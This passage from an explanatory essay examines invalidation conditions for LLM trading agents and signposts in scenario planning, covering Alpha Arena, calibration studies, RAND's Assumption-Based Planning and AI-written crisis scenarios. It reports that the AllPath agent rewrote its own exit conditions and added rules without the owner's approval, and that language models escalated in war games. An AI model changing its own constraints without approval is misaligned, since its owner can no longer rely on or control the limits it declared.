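| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, which fits the first column better.

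A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025), a sceptical blog post, compared their returns with those of simulated traders who traded at random with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the simulated traders did as well as the best model. If six such traders entered independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The market then turned, most of the gains disappeared, and the post concludes that there is very little evidence of skill. Nof1 had warned that early successes might be luck.

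Later work supports the sceptics. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times on past US stock prices and news. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. No run had a statistically significant *alpha*, the return left after accounting for the market's movement and common investment styles. Aigazine reports that a newer model, Grok 4.20, won Alpha Arena's follow-up season, and that Qwen3-Max had $5,953 of its $10,000 left at the end.

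Every contestant had to state invalidation conditions, so there was no group without them for comparison. Neither the losses nor Qwen's gain shows whether the conditions helped.

### Confidence scores on trades

Nof1 found that Qwen reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest in run after run, apparently regardless of how well the models traded. Qwen did finish first in the final table and GPT-5 last, but one short season is weak evidence of a link. Comparing models would not help a user much, because someone following Claude's trades needs to know whether those marked 0.8 do better than those marked 0.6. Nof1 published no figures on that.

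It also did not define what the score was a probability of. Suppose Claude's 0.72 meant the chance that bitcoin would reach the target before the stop-loss. The target was $2,974 away and the stop $1,665, so a price that wandered without any trend would reach the target first with probability

1,665 / (1,665 + 2,974) = 36%

If the chance of success had really been 72%, the trade would have gained about $1,040 on average before fees, a tenth of the account in less than a day. That chance is hard to believe, because all six models won only 25–30% of their trades, according to Protos. An inflated score could lead a model to bet too much, since the models were supposed to bet more when they were more confident.

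The benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores the confidence attached to each order. Ten models traded Chinese shares in a simulation covering January 2024 to April 2026, with the names and dates hidden so that the models could not rely on memory. Their calibration errors ran from 0.246 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.425 for Doubao-Seed-2.0, much larger than the 0.10 to 0.15 that Steyvers and colleagues found for models' internal probabilities on exam and trivia questions.

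Part of that error may come from how the models are asked for their confidence. For a related measure, Zhu and colleagues treat confidence as the probability that an order earns a positive return over the next period. But their published instructions to the models ask only for a number between 0 and 1, though one more sentence could define the event. A model could write 0.85 because a share looks like a good holding for a month, then score worse when the share falls the next day. If it put 0.85 on every order and half of them earned a positive return, its error would be 0.35, close to the middle of the observed range.

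Better calibration was not associated with higher profits. Qwen3.6-Plus gained 85% with a calibration error of 0.367, while Kimi-K2.6 lost 24% with a lower error of 0.306. The benchmark's orders have no field for an invalidation condition.

### Letting a program check the rules

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that uses a simple program, rather than a language model, to check its exit rules. It has run since August 2026 on a practice account with live prices. Each strategy is a file containing a prose thesis that explains the position and a set of typed rules, such as "sell all if the price is below $170". The program checks the rules every 15 to 60 minutes while the market is open. Depending on the settings, a rule that fires either triggers an order within fixed risk limits or sends the owner a request for approval.

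The sample file, for shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, puts its invalidation conditions in the thesis. They concern demand for AI chips, market share and data-centre revenue, while the typed rules deal with prices and the size and profit of the position. The program therefore monitors the price but not the reasons for owning the shares, which the agent or its owner checks only when rereading the file.

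The agent can also rewrite its invalidation conditions. Each night it reviews its strategies and may propose changes. For five weeks it applied its proposals without approval, 56 in all, and every one altered a thesis. Zhang does not report how many altered an invalidation condition. Of the changes to stop prices, four moved the stop closer to the market price and five moved it further away. Moving a stop can be reasonable, but an agent that may change its conditions at any time is not really bound by them. AllPath keeps every version of each file, so the owner can at least see the original condition. The owner, who is also the paper's first author, removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added, typically about eight days later.

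Human approval caught problems that the automatic checks could not. In an earlier period, when every proposal needed the owner's consent, the owner rejected two that had passed all the checks, because they rested on a view of the semiconductor market that the owner did not share. But the typical decision took 8.8 hours, and the longest took more than three days. That delay is acceptable for a long-term holding, but Claude's entire bitcoin trade lasted less than 16 hours. For fast trades, it makes more sense to agree on the exit condition in advance and automate the exit.

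A much larger record supports automatic exits. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two fleets of agents over about six months. The second had hundreds of agents trading perpetual futures, mostly with simulated money. Of 6,400 closed positions, 43% were up at least 3% at some point in their first day, but almost half of those ended in a loss.

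Barton and colleagues calculated that setting a fixed stop-loss 2% away and a target 4% away when each position opened would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, though no exit rule made the fleet profitable. About 60% of the gain came from avoiding *liquidations*, in which the exchange closes a leveraged position because its losses have nearly used up the stake. The simulation probably overstates the stop-loss's benefit slightly, because it filled every order at the quoted price, and a real stop can sell for less in a fast fall.

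In 131 exits with a fixed stop and target, no agent abandoned its plan. But agents that only wrote down how far the price was from liquidation took positions as large as the others did, and were liquidated more often (5.8% of the time, against 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think that agents wrote down the distance when they were already trading aggressively. Alpha Arena's invalidation conditions were also only written down, so these results are a reason to doubt that writing them restrained the models much.

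An agent can follow its exit rules and still lose money. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied four agents that their own company runs. Across 2,627 positions, mostly simulated, 97.5% of the total losses fell within the stops the agents had declared. The one agent that lost money on average kept to its stops about as well as the rest.

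All of these systems had periods when some declared exits did nothing. Four of AllPath's strategies stayed marked as drafts for days, with no stop-loss active, while every screen showed them as normal. In another case, a rule compared a position's weight with 12, meaning 12%, but the system stored 12% as 0.12, so the limit could never take effect. A technical error left 24 of 35 new positions in Barton and colleagues' fleet without protective orders during one two-day period. At Naja's company, a configuration setting switched off stop and target execution from 13 to 25 August.

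A user who saw only the declared plans would not have known this. AllPath now labels such strategies "not monitored" and shows when the program last checked the rules. Any display of an invalidation condition could include the same information, which would address the worry that a condition is useless if nobody checks it.

These fleets tested stop-losses and targets, which depend only on price. No one has yet tested whether a condition about the reasoning behind a trade adds anything to a good stop-loss.

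### Wording a condition so that it can be checked

Language models do follow clear rules. In Wang's experiments, the prompt labelled the state of the market. Adding an instruction to hold 30% cash whenever the label was "uncertain" or "risk-off" cut the share that a GPT-5.6 Luna agent held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points across six paired runs. The agent had nothing to interpret, whereas GPT-5 had to interpret its "EMA20 reclaim" condition.

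*AlphaOpsBench* (2026) lists nine decisions that fully specify a trading rule, including its data, time window, threshold and exit. An invalidation condition needs a named variable, a threshold, a time window and a data source. Few of the published conditions have all four.

| Condition | Variable | Threshold | Time window | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4H RSI breaks back below 40" | momentum index | 40 | four-hour periods, but may be unfinished ones | implied |
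| "BTC breaks below 105,000" | bitcoin's price | $105,000 | missing | implied |
| "EMA20 reclaim" | price against its average | the average | missing | implied |
| "AI chip demand deterioration" | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue growth under 15% for two quarters | revenue growth | 15% | two quarters, but growth since when? | implied |

The time window affects how many chances a condition has to occur. Claude's bitcoin plan had 443 chances to be voided if any momentary reading below 40 counted, but only four if the reading had to be the last of a four-hour period. Counting momentary readings would allow a faster reaction but raise more false alarms.

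The vaguest entry, the one about chip demand from the sample AllPath file, could be rewritten so that two people or two programs checking it would reach the same answer: "Void if the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, as stated in their quarterly results, falls from one quarter to the next twice in a row. Check when the last of the four has reported."

The new condition is also narrower than the worry behind it. Demand for chips could fall while those companies spent more on buildings, or it could hold up because other customers made up for a cut in their spending. The original phrase covers both cases, but an agent could always justify keeping its shares by denying that demand had "deteriorated". The exact version at least makes a bad choice of variable visible, so the owner can add a second condition to cover the gap.

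Handing this rewriting to a language model without checking the result would be risky. *AlphaOpsBench* tested Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on turning trading ideas for prediction markets into programs. Only 55 of 360 attempts at controlled tasks passed every check, and none of 240 attempts at real strategies had a confirmed pass. Yet 99% of the test runs on past market data finished without trouble. A program can run smoothly while checking something other than what its author meant, so the owner should test it on past dates for which the right answer is known.

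The window also has to suit the length of the plan. Two quarters of falling investment would be a reasonable warning for the Nvidia holding, which has an expected length of 18 to 24 months in the file, but would be no use for a bitcoin trade that ends the next morning.

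## Scenarios with signposts: warning of a failing assumption

The trading agents wrote conditions for plans that ended within days or months, but planners also write scenarios that run for decades. Lempert (2012) writes in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* that scenarios are meant to let people describe the future with less confidence than forecasts claim.

The annotations used for forecasts don't suit scenarios. The probability of a long, detailed scenario is nearly always small, and a small probability doesn't show whether the scenario is worth planning for. "Medium confidence" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the scenario is fairly likely to come true or only that its steps follow sensibly from one another. It is more useful for a planner to know which assumption in the plan would fail if the scenario happened, and what the first sign of that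 failure would be.

### Why a detailed story is an unlikely one

Take a company that wants to build an aluminium smelter in a country that gets its electricity from dams. An AI system writes this scenario for it: the winter is dry, the reservoirs fall below half full, the dams can't meet demand, the neighbouring country refuses to sell power, and the government rations electricity to industry. Each step is 80% likely if the ones before it have happened, so the chance of the whole story is:

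0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Every step is likely, but the story as a whole has only a one-in-three chance. With ten such steps, the chance would be 11%.

The story's chance of coming true rises from 33% to 41% after a dry winter and to 64% after the first three steps. If any step fails, the story can't come true, but the smelter may still face rationing, which a fire at a large power station could also cause. If rationing has a 15% chance whenever the story doesn't come true, its overall chance is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.15, or 43%. A wet winter would rule out the story but leave the company with a 15% risk of rationing.

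Adding a cause to an outcome cannot make it more probable, but people often judge the version with the cause more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1982 with 245 students in Canada and 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. For each question, one group judged an outcome alone and another judged the same kind of outcome with a cause.

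| Who judged | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |

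The percentages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The forecasters judged the invasion and the diplomatic break together more than three times as likely as the break from any cause. Many of them had used scenarios in their work. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but readers of real scenarios usually see only one version too.

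Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate of both happening. They also found that asking for counts instead of percentages is a partial remedy. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead, 25% made this error, and only 11% did if they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

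The smelter scenario could use the same format: "In 100 futures like this, about 33 follow this story and 43 end in rationing." The students answered questions about heart attacks rather than reading scenarios, so this wording would need its own test.

### Finding the assumption that matters

Assumption-Based Planning, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army from the late 1980s, starts from a plan instead of a story. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps.

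The first step in assumption-based planning is to list the assumptions the plan depends on. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change the plan significantly if it were false. In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" and warns that the dangerous ones are often unstated. For example, someone who books a fish restaurant for a first date may not notice they are assuming the other person eats fish.

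The second step is to mark the vulnerable assumptions, which are those that a plausible change could break within the period the plan covers. To find such changes for the Army's 30-year plan, RAND asked 16 of its analysts and visiting officers to imagine they had just woken from a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job was. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman, showed which changes they thought could upset the plan.

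The third step is to choose signposts for the assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. For the smelter, the first three steps might produce this table.

| Assumption | Would its failure change the plan? | Could it fail within ten years? | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dams can supply the smelter all year | yes | yes | reservoirs below half full on 1 April |
| The neighbour will sell power in a shortage | yes | yes | the neighbour cuts its exports in a dry month |
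| The country will still have a seaport | yes | hardly | none |
| A bus will run to the site | no | yes | none |

The fourth step is to identify *shaping actions*, which try to keep an assumption true, such as signing a long-term contract with the neighbour. The fifth is to identify *hedging actions*, which prepare for the assumption's failure, such as designing the smelter so that half of it can shut down safely. To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend writing a scenario in which the assumption has already failed. Such a scenario is relevant to the plan from the start, whereas Dewar complains that scenarios bought from consultants are often hard to relate to an organisation's decisions.

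### What makes a signpost hard to choose

A signpost has to be clear, which can be very difficult for political changes. In one of RAND's imagined worlds, the United Nations replaced the United States as the main keeper of world peace. Dewar and colleagues point out that neither a single UN intervention nor three in the next four conflicts would establish that this had happened. They advise planners to weigh the signs for and against a change and judge when the balance has become clear. Technological signposts were easier, because a public demonstration of a new weapon is visible and usually comes well before armies have it in service.

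An opponent may also fake a signpost. The planners may be the wrong people to watch for signposts, so Dewar and colleagues ask for at least a rough monitoring plan that assigns some of them to people outside the planners' organisation. This partly addresses the problem of conditions that nobody checks.

The best-known illustration of the method is a similar approach used by Royal Dutch/Shell. The company was considering an expensive platform in a North Sea gas field, and the case for it assumed that gas prices would not fall. They might fall if Western Europe dropped its informal agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of its gas market. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up to the West, then looked for politicians and economists who might lead such a change. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev brought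 Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser.

This was an impressive choice of signpost, but it gave no guide to timing. Eight years later, Dewar and colleagues could say only that the 35% limit looked likely to fall. Shell is also a famous example because its planners were right, and companies seldom write about signposts that never appeared or that appeared and meant nothing.

Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and they judge theirs a success because planners found it useful. That is a weak test, since people can find a method useful without making better plans. Dewar adds that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented. Dewar describes two parts of the method as especially effective, the search for hidden assumptions and the writing of scenarios, but does not include signposts. In an example of the search for hidden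 assumptions, Dewar's team told a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

### Can signposts do without probabilities?

Planners often leave probabilities out on purpose. They work under *deep uncertainty*, where experts don't know or can't agree on how likely the possible outcomes are, and they argue that a made-up number would narrow their view. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the Army's long-held assumption that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran the continent, because the Europeans asked the Army to leave, or because the threat disappeared. The threat disappeared, which few people would have picked as the most plausible of the three. Writing a signpost for each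 possibility would have kept planners watching for this one, which they might have dropped if they had kept only the most likely.

Scoblic and Tetlock give the forecasters' reply in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* article. Their example is RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, titled "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding". They argue that if China might rise, fall or do anything in between, a government can't prepare for all of it and has no reason to start with one possibility over another. Decision-makers therefore need to know which future is most likely.

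The RAND method itself runs into this difficulty. When a list of vulnerable assumptions gets too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest cutting it by risk, which they define as roughly the importance of an assumption multiplied by the probability that it fails. They advise planners to resist cutting for as long as possible, but an organisation with limited time has to rank the assumptions, and it can't do that without some idea of how likely each one is to fail.

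Those probabilities can be rough. If a backup power supply for the smelter costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss from rationing, it is worth buying whenever the chance of rationing is above 10%. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 20% or 60% can still agree to buy it. If their estimates run from 5% to 40%, they need more evidence, because the estimates fall on both sides of 10%.

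Choosing a signpost also requires judging how much more likely the sign is in one scenario than in the others. Suppose the four Chinese futures start at 25% each, and a certain event has a 40% chance of happening on the way to "Triumphant", 20% on the way to "Ascendant" and 10% on the way to each of the other two. If the event happens, "Triumphant" rises to 50%, "Ascendant" stays at 25%, and the others fall to 12.5% each. An event with a 20% chance in all four would leave the probabilities unchanged, however dramatic it was. Planners can and should make this comparison for every signpost, even if they refuse to put a number on any scenario.

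Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away, so a probability for China in 2050 would mean very little. They propose breaking each scenario into a cluster of short-term questions that forecasters can answer. For the scenario "Triumphant China", they ask whether China will control a disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state broadcaster will overtake Voice of America among African audiences. Each question has to be precise enough that someone who knew the future could answer it without asking what it meant. A checkable trading condition has to meet much the same standard.

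The advantage over an ordinary signpost is that the warning can come before the event. If forecasters raise the chance of a Chinese takeover of the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy gets a warning while Taiwan still holds the island. The main drawback used to be the time forecasters had to spend, but AI forecasters could now update hundreds of such questions every day. The article makes a strong case for combining the two methods, though it reports no trial of the combination.

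### Scenarios and forecasts in experiments

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, compared forecasts with scenarios as ways of presenting uncertainty. Participants used one of two versions of a computer tool to explore a large set of options and recommend a policy for managing a fishery. Columbia Climate School's description of the planned research, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, outlines a problem in which scientists disagreed about how many fish people could catch without depleting the stock, and one adaptive strategy would meet the conflicting goals across a wide range of possibilities. The forecast version of the tool was to give best-estimate probabilities.

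People explored the options in similar ways with either tool, but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose *robust* strategies, which perform well across the full range of uncertainty. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to these participants paying more attention to the worst cases.

Whether that makes scenarios better depends on how far the probabilities deserve trust. The payoffs in this table are invented.

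| Policy | Stock is healthy | Stock is weak | Average if 80% likely to be healthy | Average if 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fixed catch | 100 | −50 | 70 | 25 |
| Adaptive catch | 60 | 20 | 52 | 40 |

The adaptive policy never does badly, but it is the better choice on average only if the chance of a healthy stock is below about 64%. Someone who has a reliable forecast of 80% but chooses the adaptive policy for fear of the worst case gives up 18 points on average. The policy is much easier to defend when scientists can't agree on the chance, as in the experiment.

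Phadnis (2017) found that experts preferred more flexible investments after practising scenario planning. The scenarios' effect on an expert's judgement depended on how confident the expert had been beforehand.

Analysts can also use a computer model to find scenarios. They run the model many times with different assumptions, then look for what the runs in which a policy fails have in common. The resulting scenario describes the conditions under which the policy fails, so it is close to an invalidation condition for the policy. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) tested such scenarios with behavioural experiments and interviews. The experts they interviewed found traditional scenarios easier to understand, but thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing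 choices.

Planners who avoid probabilities usually ask for "plausible" futures instead, because they believe the word makes people think more broadly. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* with 264 graduates recruited online. Each participant studied diagrams of the forces that affect British house prices and Covid-19 deaths in England. They saw the August 2021 figures, including a house price of £264,244, and gave high and low values for six or twelve months later. The researchers asked some participants for "surprising" values, others for "plausible" values and others for "probable" ones.

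| Word in the instructions | High house price | Low house price | Gap between them | Gap for monthly Covid deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £385,000 | £191,000 | £193,000 | 25,000 |
| Plausible | £313,000 | £222,000 | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Probable | £307,000 | £232,000 | £76,000 | 5,100 |

These are rounded averages across simple and complex versions of the diagrams, which did not differ significantly in their effect. (The published tables label the high and low figures as distances from the starting value, but the arithmetic works only if they are the estimates themselves.)

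Asking for "surprising" values rather than "plausible" ones roughly doubled the range of house prices. It more than tripled the range for Covid deaths, though much of that increase came from a few enormous answers. "Plausible" and "probable" produced similar ranges. The difference was barely significant for house prices, on a one-sided test, and not significant for deaths.

This weakens the usual defence of scenarios, because if people take "plausible" to mean much the same as "probable", the word neither broadens their thinking nor warns them that a story may be unlikely. But a wider range is not necessarily better, because preparing for more extreme outcomes costs more. The participants also made no decisions and, unlike most people in a planning exercise, were not experts in the subject.

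### When an AI system writes the scenario

Policymakers used fictional scenarios to predict the effects of new technologies before AI systems could write them, and *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) criticises this habit. AI makes the habit easier to fall into, because a language model can produce a hundred crisis stories in an afternoon, with dates, troop movements and the reasoning of foreign leaders. Every added detail makes a story less probable and, if Tversky and Kahneman's results carry over, may make it more believable.

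Planners ask for scenarios to explore what might go wrong, but a commander who sees one on a screen with a map and a percentage can easily take it as a prediction, and then as a reason to act. The danger is greatest in a nuclear crisis, where there is little past experience to compare the scenario with and little time to question it.

Repetition makes this worse. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a confrontation over Taiwan and 30 end with a nuclear strike. The 30% measures how often the model writes that ending, and the real chance could be a hundred times smaller. Models may well write too many such endings, because historians and strategists have written far more about crises that escalated than about those that didn't. In war games, language models have repeatedly escalated when staying neutral would have made more sense.

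Signposts can also mislead in a crisis because each side reacts to the other. If one government raises its alert level after reading a simulation, its rival may do the same. The first government then sees what its scenario listed as a warning of attack, though its own alert caused it. A signpost is much better evidence when the people watching for it can't cause it.

This case against AI-written scenarios rests on argument rather than experiment, and the same systems could help by writing stories in which both sides back down. Research on city planning offers some evidence about how people react to polished simulations. *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2026) compared two planning organisations in the western United States that used UrbanSim, a program that draws on machine learning to project the effects of policies 20 years ahead. UrbanSim produces maps and figures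 for individual plots of land instead of written stories.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes the study, which drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Planners at the first organisation, which the researchers call Ocean, showed the public as much detail as possible, with 3D graphics and language suggesting that "this will happen". People became absorbed in the simulation, took it for the real future and no longer saw why they needed the planners. Planners at the second, called Mountain, limited the detail, used ordinary charts and presented the program as one tool among several. Their audience kept treating the results as uncertain and relying on the planners' judgement.

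The contrast is believable but hard to interpret, since the two organisations may differ in many ways besides their graphics. The study is also mainly about whether experts keep their authority, not whether the public understands the future or the city gets a better plan. Mountain protected its planners' position partly by limiting the public's part in the modelling. A planner could instead show the detailed picture with a signpost beside it, though nobody in the study tried this. The signpost might read, "This map assumes that the rail line opens by 2032. If construction has not begun by 2029, ignore it."

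### Do people act on a stated condition?

A signpost helps only if readers remember it, notice when it appears and then change their view. Gong and colleagues measured which strategy people chose, and Derbyshire and colleagues measured how wide a range people gave. Neither of these experiments nor the War College experiment on intelligence reports measured whether people act on a signpost.

Intelligence agencies have long used such lists. In the early 1960s, American officials drew up a set of actions, such as large troop movements, that might come before an attack by the Soviet Union or China. Scoblic and Tetlock describe two problems with this practice. First, people who have imagined a scenario judge it more likely and are readier to see signs of it. Second, analysts are often poor at recognizing important events as they happen. They cite a statistical analysis of nearly two million State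 Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they were reporting.

The diplomats had no list of signposts fixed in advance, so their record shows why such a list might help, but not whether it does. A precise threshold leaves less room for misjudging an event, but a reader may still look only for signs that the scenario is coming true, which is a reason to show signs against it as well.

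A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give people forecasts or scenarios, including an invalidation condition for only some of them, and a few weeks later show everyone except a control group a batch of news containing the relevant event. They would then ask for new estimates and compare the change in each with the change the event justified. The control group would get news without the event, to show whether people's estimates shift anyway.

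The losses could add up quickly. If 70% of readers remember the condition, 60% of those notice the event and half of those revise their estimate, only 21% of all readers respond:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

A third group could receive an automatic alert when the condition was met. They would not have to remember the condition or notice that it had been met, so if half of them still revised, the share who responded would rise from 21% to 50%. The experiment would also show whether people who had seen the condition in advance took the alert more seriously than people who had not.
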